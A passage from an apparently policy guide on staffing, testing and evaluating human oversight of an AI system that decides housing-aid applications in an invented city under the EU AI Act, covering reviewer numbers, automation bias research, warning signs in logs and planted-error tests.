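**Breaks and rotation.** The EDPS recommends that operators do nothing else while they oversee a system, rotate across tasks to avoid habituation, and have "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions. Deciding whether a family with an eviction notice gets aid is both high-stakes and distressing. The city could have caseworkers review refusals in the morning and decide ordinary applications by hand in the afternoon. It would need twice as many trained reviewers, each for half the time, but they would stay in practice at deciding cases themselves. Gaube and colleagues warn that people can lose this ability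 as they come to rely on AI.

### How many reviewers the housing office needs

Suppose a proper review takes 15 minutes, each reviewer has six hours a day for reviews, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong decisions they see. The system makes six errors a day, four among the 50 refusals and two among the 150 grants.

| | All 200 decisions | Only the 50 refusals | All 200, one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
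| Hours of review a day | 50 | 12.5 | 6 |
| Reviewers on duty | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Minutes per case | 15 | 15 | 1.8 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 2.4 | 3.6 | Probably far more than 2.4 |

If reviewers check every decision, they miss 40% of the six daily errors, or 2.4 a day. If they check only the refusals, they miss 1.6 of the four errors there and never see the two wrong grants, so 3.6 errors a day get through. These figures exclude correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. They also assume that reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, which the city would have to test.

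Reviewing the refusals takes about five hours for each error caught. Reviewing the grants as well takes another 37.5 hours a day and catches 1.2 more errors, or about 31 hours per error. These figures support the mixed design described earlier, in which caseworkers decide every refusal but check only a sample of the grants.

Three reviewers have 18 hours between them, 5.5 more than the refusals need. Checking a sample of 15 grants takes 3.75 hours, and correcting 2.4 refusals at 20 minutes each takes 48 minutes, which leaves just under an hour for busier days. If the city also introduced the AI agent described earlier, reviewing its reductions and document requests would take another 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the office would need a fourth reviewer.

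The city should not round down to two reviewers. They would have 12 hours a day for 12.5 hours of work, so two refusals a day would go unreviewed even if the reviewers did nothing else. After 20 working days, 40 households would be waiting for a decision or would have received one that nobody had checked.

**Cover for absence.** These are the numbers of people needed on duty, so the city has to appoint more. If each reviewer is away one working day in five for holidays, illness or training, and the city appoints exactly three, all three are present on only about 51% of days. With five, at least three are present on about 94% of days. The real figure may be lower because caseworkers tend to be away at the same times, such as during flu outbreaks and school holidays. The training plan covers all twelve caseworkers in the invented office, so deputies are available as long as their managers release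 them from other work.

The 15-minute estimate is the most uncertain figure in the calculation. Before launch, the city should time its own caseworkers on a few dozen closed files, including some difficult ones. If the average were 25 minutes, the refusals alone would need four reviewers on duty.

### Why an overseer without time is not enough

A single reviewer assigned all 200 decisions can review 24 properly and has to approve the other 176 without a proper check. Reviewers under this pressure may also take shortcuts. McClune cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading, and links this to the volume of work. A housing office could have the same problem if an overloaded reviewer asked a chatbot to summarise the files.

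An appointment like this does not satisfy Article 26(2). In the text published by the European Commission, deployers must assign oversight to people "who have" the necessary support, so a city cannot assign the role now and postpone the support until the next budget. Time is the most basic kind of support because an overseer cannot use the other kinds without it.

A city might cite Article 26(3), which preserves its freedom to organise its own resources, but only "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures". The city can therefore decide how to staff the task, but not whether to staff it. A stronger objection is that the Act doesn't specify minutes or staff numbers, whereas the Platform Work Directive requires "sufficient human resources". A court could therefore allow deployers some leeway over what is necessary, but it is hard to imagine it accepting 1.8 minutes for a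 task that takes 15.

Having one overseer for 200 decisions is not unlawful in itself. It depends on whether the overseer has enough time for the task. The same person could monitor the daily counts and review a sample of 20 decisions in six hours. Whether such light oversight would be enough for decisions about people's homes depends on the risk, and for the refusals it probably would not be.

### What to do when staff are short

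Suppose only one of the twelve caseworkers has finished the training when the hypothetical system is due to launch. The other eleven can each decide ten applications a day by hand, or 110 in total. The city then has several options.

- **Automate fewer decisions.** One reviewer can check up to 24 refusals, which come from about 96 applications at the usual rate. The other caseworkers decide the remaining 104 by hand. This only just works, and fails on the first day that someone is ill.
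- **Narrow the scope.** The system decides only the simplest kind of application, such as renewals with unchanged income. If these make up 100 of the 200 applications but only ten of the refusals, the reviewer needs 2.5 hours for the refusals and has 3.5 hours left for corrections and a sample of grants. The others decide 100 applications by hand.
- **Slow down.** The system handles all 200 applications, but no refusal goes out until the reviewer has checked it. With 50 refusals coming in and 24 going out, 130 are waiting after a week.
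- **Do not use the system yet.** The city postpones the launch until enough reviewers are ready.

Narrowing the scope is usually the best choice, because it keeps the system away from the cases where it is most likely to do harm. Slowing down suits a short gap, such as a week when two of three reviewers are ill. Once all three are back and can check 72 refusals a day, they can clear the backlog of 130 in about six working days if they postpone the grant sample. Slowing down does not suit a lasting shortage, because the queue keeps growing and national law may set a deadline for deciding applications.

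Postponing the system or switching it off would leave the city short of staff, because deciding all 200 applications by hand would take 20 caseworkers and it has 12. But the Act contains no exception for public bodies that cannot find staff. If the other options fail, the city has to accept longer waiting times or pay for more staff, and it should weigh both against the system's benefits before buying it.

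### Who takes the blame

Some caseworkers will hesitate to accept the role even with good conditions, because their name will appear beside every refusal they confirm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) supports their concern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. This protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

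One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States in March 1979. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish argues that attention to the operators' mistakes obscured the role of the designers, managers and regulators who had set the conditions in which they worked.

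The same could easily happen in the invented city. A reviewer confirms a wrong refusal in the 41st file of the day, and a family loses its flat. The log contains the reviewer's name but not the name of whoever set the staffing level. If the mandate limited reviewers to 24 files a day, investigators would also have to ask who assigned the other 17. The EDPS gives a similar example for root-cause analysis, in which an operator misses a critical alert and investigators should ask why the procedures allowed so many alerts to pile up.

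A mandate should not excuse every failure by an overseer. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, who was meant to take over in an emergency, was watching a television programme on a phone. The EDPS reports that American accident investigators criticised both the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to design a system that guarded against it. In the housing office, a reviewer who had time to open a file but confirmed the refusal without reading it should answer for that, but not for files above the daily limit, errors the file did not reveal, or decisions the city chose not to review.

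A badly written mandate can make the problem worse. If it makes a caseworker fully responsible but the city does not give them enough time for the work, their signature becomes evidence against them. The promises of time and help must therefore bind the city, and overseers need the right to return files or give up the role without penalty.

The mandate is also only an internal document, so it does not bind a court deciding whether an official was negligent, and national law determines when officials are personally liable. It cannot influence press coverage either. The city can promise to cover an overseer's legal costs where the law allows, and to disclose its own staffing decisions when it explains a failure to the public.

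## How oversight fails in practice and how the failure shows

Even well-trained overseers with good working conditions can fail to correct wrong decisions. Researchers have studied this in experiments, where they know which answers are wrong, and in public offices, where they usually know only how often officials overrode the system. Some people follow the system blindly. Others overturn correct outputs, or correct errors for one group of people but not for another.

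### When a correction takes extra work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in its evidence on automation bias. According to the review, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when the correction took extra effort. The experiment's full results, in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), are more mixed.

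Online workers checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted the errors. Half the workers only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them. The researchers measured performance on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

Participants who had to enter the right figure objected less often because of the extra work. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other half, but the two halves were about equally accurate after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

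Equal accuracy is not enough in a benefits office, because letting a wrong refusal stand does far more harm than doubting a correct one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group look for errors and another correct them. The city could partly adopt this by letting the reviewer reverse the refusal at once while a colleague spends the 20 minutes calling other offices.

The kind of error mattered far more than the extra work. Participants caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that took an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. Caseworkers will probably also notice a mistyped income more easily than a misapplied rule, which is another reason to choose overseers who know housing law.

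A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, and neither did three wrong figures in a row at the start. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between these people may explain the gap. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused.

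### Overseers with preferences of their own

The Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which professionals put their company's interests above fairness, is also the largest test of whether overseers stop a discriminatory system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how it worked. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well.

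Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made twelve choices, each between two of these people, as if hiring them or lending them money. They earned more if the person they chose performed well. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

The researchers warned the last group that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as often as the others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI did not, and those who used the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, despite the warning.

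Yet even when the AI clearly recommended one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to choose the kind of applicant they liked.

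EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. This is right about the kind of oversight tested, but the professionals had no guidance on when to override and never learned whether their decisions had been right. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of them asked for both. If the invented city lets its reviewers override without saying what counts as a good reason, it should expect some to follow their own preferences.

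Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc had already studied this problem in the public sector. In three Dutch experiments, published in 2023, they gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants thought an algorithm had made the prediction, and others thought a human expert had.

| Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | More deference when the advice fitted a stereotype? |
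|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
| 904 members of the public | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a low rating for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They suspect that the civil servants avoided it because a recent scandal had made them alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities, partly with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. If that explanation is right, the civil servants' alertness may fade as memories of the scandal do.

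Participants in the experiments may have relied too much on both the algorithm and the expert, so the results do not show that people are immune to bad advice.

### Why the experiments disagree

The choice of participants seems to partly explain why some studies find automation bias and others do not. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the result and earned more by finishing quickly. The West Point cadets, who followed wrong advice less often than the public did, fit the same pattern.

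Trained caseworkers should therefore do better than the online workers in *Bias in the Loop*. But those workers needed only about nine minutes for all ten figures, whereas reviewers in the invented city work six hours a day. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a longer task might have shown effects of tiredness.

A larger gap in the evidence concerns omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. All of these experiments, like the West Point study, had people decide after seeing advice, so they reveal little about such errors. Because omission errors are the main danger in the invented city, the results may be too optimistic for it.

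### Officials who could override and rarely did

The Polish system for profiling jobseekers, described earlier, used 24 details about each person, including age, gender and disability. It put about 30% of people into a category that received little help from job centres. Early statistics in *Poland*, an article by the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, indicate that clerks overrode just under 1% of results.

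Good results are unlikely to explain this. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and the state audit office found that it was ineffective and could discriminate. The clerks had heavy workloads and feared their supervisors, and HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. It is therefore hard to tell from the clerks' behaviour whether they trusted the system.

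Appeals were not a reliable check either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the reform deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal, although AlgorithmWatch reports that many still complained under general administrative law. In the end, outsiders stopped the system. The digital rights group Panoptykon obtained the scoring rules, and Poland's human rights commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court. In 2018, the court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use. The government then decided to abolish the profiling by December 2019.

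Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack a woman again after she has reported him. The risk level determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. In a 2022 external audit, the non-profit Eticas reported that officers kept the system's level in about 95% of cases.

Nobody knows how often the officers should have raised the risk level, so the 95% figure does not prove that they were careless. But some women were killed after officers left the level unchanged. In 2024, the New York Times reported on a judicial review of 98 homicides. VioGén had rated 55 of the women killed as at low or negligible risk. Spain's interior ministry introduced a new version in 2025 without the lowest risk category.

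### A public office that did override

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a counterexample. Since August 2016, staff at its child welfare hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report of neglect or abuse. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or higher, the software flags the case for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

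*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies how officials responded when a technical fault temporarily gave some families the wrong score. Officials overrode 34% of the mandatory flags, and 43% of those that the correct score would not have triggered. They also noticed some scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, but around 30% of the others.

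De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons. Staff could still open the original records, which contained the correct information. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool also showed only a score. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded staff that they did not need to look further.

The result is encouraging but modest, because staff still accepted 57% of the mistaken flags. "Correct" here also means the score the model should have produced, which may be wrong about the child. Some overrides may reflect a shortage of investigators, because the county investigates about as many cases as it can afford. Staff who start after an agency adopts a tool may never learn to work without it, so new caseworkers in the invented city should decide applications by hand for some months before they review the system's refusals.

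### Does oversight make flawed systems acceptable?

The American scholar Ben Green thinks requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, yet the policies give governments a reason to use faulty or controversial systems. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official using the system instead of the agency's leaders or the vendor.

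Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead.

The strength of his first claim depends on whether people have information that the system lacks. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But where people alone did better than the AI, the combination did better than either. The Allegheny staff had records that contradicted the score, and a caseworker in the invented city may know that a couple has separated. A reviewer who sees only the data that the system used has much less to add.

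Green's second claim can hold even when oversight catches many errors. Suppose the invented city's reviewers catch 60% of wrong refusals, which would be a respectable result. In a month with 80 wrong refusals, 32 would still stand. If the city council would never have accepted a system with this record but agreed because "a person checks everything", it has adopted a flawed system because of the promise of oversight, as Green describes.

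Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, names automation bias and treats oversight as an addition to good data and testing. But the Act does not expressly require a public body to prove before launch that its own caseworkers find errors. The body should require this proof of itself, because otherwise the first evidence that caseworkers miss errors will come from households it has wrongly refused.

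Johann Laux accepts much of the evidence against human overseers but concludes that oversight should be designed to allow for their failures. In a 2024 article on "institutionalised distrust", he points out that democracies limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts review decisions rather than simply trusting officials to be competent and honest. He proposes six principles of this kind for human oversight: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability that includes the courts, and transparency.

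The one-year mandate and the second reviewer in the invented city both fit his approach. Collective decisions take the most staff time of the six, because two people have to read each file. They also help less when both reviewers share a prejudice, so a second reviewer is a poor remedy for selective adherence.

**Conditions for effective oversight.** Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) ask what an overseer needs in order to reduce risks at all. They name four conditions:

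- enough causal power over the system and its effects
- suitable access to knowledge about the situation
- self-control, which tiredness or stress can weaken
- intentions that fit the role.

These conditions help to explain why oversight failed in different cases. The Polish clerks formally had causal power, but they lacked the time to learn about the person in front of them. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had the power to choose and knew that the generic AI could discriminate, but many of them seem to have lacked the intention to prevent it. More training on the software would not have solved either problem.

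Gaube and colleagues likewise require that overseers understand when to act and have the control to do so. They warn that poor arrangements create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. An office cannot tell from either group's conditions how many errors it will find, so the conditions cannot replace the evidence that Green wants. Green also favours stronger institutions, and he disagrees with Laux mainly about whether an agency may start using a system before it has shown that its oversight works.

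### Warning signs in the records

A public body usually has to judge its oversight from records that don't show which decisions were wrong. Five patterns should make it suspicious, although each can have a harmless cause. The figures below assume that the invented system proposes 1,000 refusals, 80 of them wrong, in a month of 20 working days.

**Almost no overrides** in the log can be a sign that oversight is failing. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, the log should contain about 48 justified overrides. Three would mean they caught less than 4%. The harmless explanation is that the system has improved. If only five refusals were wrong that month, three overrides would be a good result. Reviewers may also correct cases in ways the log does not count, for instance by asking households to apply again. Or, as in Poland, they may see the errors but find it too hard or too risky to change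 them, in which case more training would not solve the problem.

The city therefore needs a separate estimate of the error rate, for example from a careful second review of a random sample. A high override rate does not prove that oversight works either, because reviewers may be overturning correct refusals.

**A very short review suggests that the reviewer did not read the file.** A 900-word file takes almost four minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a reviewer who confirms the refusal after 40 seconds has probably not read it all in that time. This can be legitimate, because some refusals need only a glance, for example when the applicant lives in another city. The reviewer may also have read the documents in another program before opening the screen where the clock starts. The city should therefore set a minimum plausible time for each kind of refusal and ask reviewers about the cases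 below it.

A long review is weak evidence that oversight is effective. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants spent an average of 55 seconds per figure, both on those they judged correctly and on those they judged wrongly. Those who took longest over the whole task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. In one of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, people without expert knowledge could use the internet to check answers from GPT-4, an older language model. Afterwards, they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

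Reviewers' focus may matter more than the time they spend. In the other study, participants who first read arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, although their overall accuracy did not improve. The invented city could try showing the strongest argument for a grant beside each proposed refusal, and check whether reviewers begin to overturn correct refusals.

If reviewers override a smaller share of refusals on busy days, they may be confirming cases to get through the queue. Suppose they override 4.8% on ordinary days, which have 50 refusals, but only 2% on days with 70. The city should compare the rates over several weeks, because ordinary days average only 2.4 overrides, and about one in eleven will have none by chance. Over ten busy days, the usual rate would produce about 34 overrides, so a total of 14 would be unlikely to be due to chance.

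The cases may still differ. If the extra work consists of simple renewals, the system probably makes fewer errors with them, so the override rate should fall. Time pressure also doesn't always make people rely more on a system. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance and another in which it reduced reliance. The city should compare the same kind of application on quiet and busy days before it concludes that reviewers are overloaded.

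**Overrides concentrated on one group.** Suppose the 1,000 refusals concern 600 citizens and 400 foreign nationals, and reviewers correctly override 42 of the first and six of the second. This looks like selective adherence. Yet the same overrides are compatible with two very different situations:

| | Citizens | Foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 600 | 400 |
| Justified overrides | 42 | 6 |
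| **If the system errs equally often for both groups** | | |
| Wrong refusals | 48 | 32 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 88% | 19% |
| **If the system errs mostly with citizens** | | |
| Wrong refusals | 70 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 60% | 60% |

In the first situation, the reviewers neglect foreign nationals. In the second, they treat both groups alike, but the system makes more errors about citizens, which could happen if more of them were self-employed and the system misread irregular incomes. Equal override rates can be just as misleading, because reviewers could be neglecting a group for which the system makes more errors. Only checking a sample of refusals from each group can show whether reviewers are neglecting one of them.

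In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared cases that the correct score would have flagged. They found no sign that staff were less willing to follow the policy for one race than another in a way that made earlier inequalities worse. The rate of investigation did not vary with the poverty of the neighbourhood either.

**Errors found on appeal.** If 25 households win appeals against the month's refusals while reviewers have overridden only five, applicants may be finding errors that the reviewers should have caught. An appeal can also succeed because the household sends a document the reviewer never had, or because a court has since changed the interpretation of a rule. For each successful appeal, the city should therefore check whether the reviewer could have found the error in the file at the time. If 20 of the 25 households sent a missing payslip only when they appealed, the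 application form may need more attention than the reviewers do.

A lack of appeals does not show that decisions are correct, because some households do not know they can appeal and others cannot wait months for an answer. Successful appeals also provide no information about applications that were wrongly granted.

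## Testing whether overseers catch errors

Daily records can suggest that caseworkers are missing errors. A city can check by giving them files for which it already knows the right answers.

Article 14(1) is a good reason to test whether overseers catch errors, because whether oversight is effective depends on its results. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harms from the system become less likely and less severe. They also warn that overseers can introduce errors of their own. The invented city therefore needs to know how many decisions are wrong before and after review, which it can't learn by counting trained caseworkers or override buttons.

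### Checklists and empirical tests

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect compliance testing to settle somewhere between checklists and empirical tests.

With a checklist, an auditor checks items taken from Article 14, such as whether the overseer knows about automation bias, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but an office can pass every item while its caseworkers miss most errors. It is also hard to know when the list is complete, because an auditor could always add another item, such as a further skill or a maximum shift length.

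In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while someone records whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and make the right correction. This gives direct evidence, but it requires people who can design and analyse such studies, and the results may not hold in another office. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test after updates or staff changes.

Both methods are limited because there is no single definition of fairness to test against and awareness of a bias is hard to measure. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

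They suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. This order would miss cases where the checklist gives a clear but wrong result. The Polish job centres would have passed a checklist item on whether clerks had the authority to override the system, although the clerks hardly ever used it. The cost of an empirical test is also less of an obstacle for one office than for researchers, because the city only has to learn how its own caseworkers perform with its own system. It can use a checklist to confirm that training took place and an empirical test to find out whether caseworkers catch errors.

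The draft European standard on human oversight may require providers to do something similar. DIN's contents list for the draft includes the heading "Testing for automation bias", directly after one on awareness of the bias.

### A planted-error test, step by step

AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether people notice. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and for training. In AESIA's example, a family aid system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official has to spot this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right amount.

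The invented city could run such a test on refusals as follows.

1. **Write a plan.** The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends documenting the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. The ICO's *Human review* is guidance on British law, but the advice works anywhere. The city should set its targets before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to call whatever it gets good enough.
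2. **Collect wrong refusals.** The most realistic ones are past refusals that caseworkers or appeal bodies have corrected, with the personal details changed. The collection should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. All the systems together missed seven, and in each of the seven Litvak had deleted something. Caseworkers may differ from AI systems, but they too could easily overlook a child whom the system left out of the calculation.
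3. **Agree on the right answers.** Two experienced caseworkers decide each file independently, and the city drops any file on which they disagree. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, acknowledges that the human labels it treated as correct were themselves judgements and could be wrong. If the test covers fairness, the city also has to choose a standard. Laux and Ruschemeier raise the question of whether the provider's definition of fairness binds the deployer's overseers.
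4. **Add correct refusals.** The city could mix 50 wrong refusals with 200 correct ones. Litvak did not measure false positives, so the results do not show how often the AI systems objected to passages that were fine.
5. **Keep reviewers blind.** Caseworkers may know that they are taking a test, but not how many files are wrong or which ones. They should have the usual screen and the usual 15 minutes per file.
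6. **Score the answers.** A reviewer catches an error only by reaching the right decision. Someone who notices the wrong income but enters another wrong amount has not helped the household.
7. **Repeat the test** with new files, at least after every update that changes the model.

Planted errors have to look real. Many airports project X-ray images of weapons onto images of passengers' bags to keep their security staff alert. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, and 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. Screeners gave the example of a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. In a housing file, a payslip in the wrong typeface could reveal the test, and the city would then be measuring how well caseworkers recognise test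 files.

The share of wrong files in the test also affects the result. Screeners miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare, because they become less inclined to raise the alarm. In the suggested test, 20% of the files are wrong, compared with 8% of the invented system's refusals in normal use, so the test will probably overstate how well the caseworkers catch errors. A test with 8% wrong files would need 625 files to include 50 wrong ones, and would take 156 hours to review instead of 62.5. The smaller test is a reasonable compromise if the city reports this difference with the result.

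Caseworkers may score low because they trust the system too much (automation bias) or because they do not know the rules. To find out which, the city can give half of them the same files without the system's output. Suppose these caseworkers decide 80% of the planted cases correctly, while those who see the system's refusal first decide only 60% correctly. The output then probably accounts for the 20-percentage-point difference, and more lessons in housing law would not remove it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, also recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults reviewers find unaided.

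The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience became significantly less accurate.

The ICO suggests a harsher version, which it calls mystery shopping. When a reviewer disagrees with the AI, the tester supplies misleading information to see whether the reviewer gives in. In the city's test, the software could display a plausible but false reason for the refusal after a caseworker objects, and a caseworker who has read the payslip should maintain the objection.

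*Beyond accuracy* points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the invented system's alerts flag three of the six wrong decisions and caseworkers catch 60% of those, the office corrects 1.8 of the six, or 30%. The city should therefore enter some planted applications at the start of the process, where the alert rules can miss them, instead of sending them all straight to reviewers.

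The public body can test the technical monitor in a similar way, by raising the number of refusals in a test copy from 50 to 80 a day and timing how long someone takes to react. This tests for omission errors, which the experiments on AI advice did not cover.

### Why AESIA keeps planted errors out of live work

AESIA wants the forced error mode to work only in test environments, because deliberate errors in live operation could lead to real ones. In the invented city, if nobody caught a planted refusal during live operation, a family would receive it.

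*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2020, sets rules for planting images of weapons during ordinary baggage screening at airports. Screeners must not get any hint that an image is coming. Afterwards, a message shows them whether they found the weapon, missed it or raised a false alarm. The software must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers this technique a useful model for overseeing automated decisions, because it keeps people attentive and gives them feedback when real failures are rare.

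But missing a planted weapon does no harm because the bag contains no real one, whereas a false decision about a real household remains in force until someone corrects it. To imitate the airports, the city would have to invent whole households and make sure that their files cannot reach the payment and letter systems. This would still go against AESIA's advice, and real families would have to wait while caseworkers handled the invented ones.

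AESIA's restriction is therefore sensible for a benefits office, but it makes the test results less realistic. Caseworkers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so the city should assume that they catch fewer errors in daily work than in the test.

### Catch rate, false alarms and willingness to object

The test measures reviewers' catch rate, which is the share of wrong decisions they correct, and their false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct decisions they change. If the invented city's caseworkers correct 30 of the 50 wrong refusals and overturn 10 of the 200 correct ones, their catch rate is 60% and their false-alarm rate is 5%.

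An overseer who objects more readily will catch more errors but also overturn more correct refusals, so the two rates tend to rise together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore proposes using signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to recognise errors from their readiness to report them.

The theory assumes that each file leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong refusals look more suspicious on average, but some of them look fine and some correct refusals look odd. The reviewer objects when the impression passes a personal threshold. *Sensitivity* measures how far apart the two kinds of file are for this reviewer, and the *criterion* measures how high the threshold is:

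*sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

*criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]*

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, where 50% becomes 0. For the city's caseworkers, *z*(60%) is 0.253 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. Their sensitivity is therefore about 1.90, where 0 would mean that they were guessing. Their criterion is about 0.70, and because it is positive, they are reluctant to object.

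A colleague with the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0 would catch 83% of the wrong refusals but overturn 17% of the correct ones. Distinguishing sensitivity from criterion helps the city choose a remedy. Caseworkers with low sensitivity may need more knowledge, better information or more time. If their sensitivity is good but their criterion is high, the city should ask whether they are afraid to override the system or unsure when they are allowed to.

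The formula for sensitivity is not fully reliable. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) analysed how 31 airport screeners inspected 128 images, under normal instructions and under instructions to object more readily. The second instruction should have changed only the screeners' criterion, but their calculated sensitivity also fell. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a variant that gives the false-alarm rate half as much weight. The standard formula rates the invented city's reluctant caseworkers and their more willing colleague equally, but on this variant the reluctant caseworkers score 1.36 and their colleague 1.80. Nobody knows which version suits housing files better, so the city should always report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate alongside any combined score.

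### How many files the test needs

A catch rate from a small test is only a rough estimate. If caseworkers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%, and any true catch rate in that range fits the result reasonably well. If they catch 120 of 200, the interval is 53% to 67%, so planting four times as many errors only narrows it by about half.

The city should account for this uncertainty when it writes its target. Suppose the plan requires evidence that caseworkers catch at least half of all wrong refusals. Catching 120 out of 200 meets the requirement because the whole confidence interval lies above 50%. Catching 30 out of 50 is the same rate, but it does not meet the requirement because the interval extends below 50%.

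Results for individuals are far less certain. If a caseworker sees five files with errors and catches three, the interval for their catch rate is 23% to 88%, so the city learns almost nothing about their ability. The city should use a small test to judge its oversight as a whole and keep individual scores out of appraisals.

The intervals also assume that the files are independent. If four caseworkers review the same 50 wrong files, the city's 200 answers are not independent, because a difficult file is difficult for all of them. The city would do better to run the test every three months with 50 new wrong files. After a year it would have tested 200 files, and it could combine the results as long as neither the system nor the team had changed much.

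### When review creates more errors than it removes

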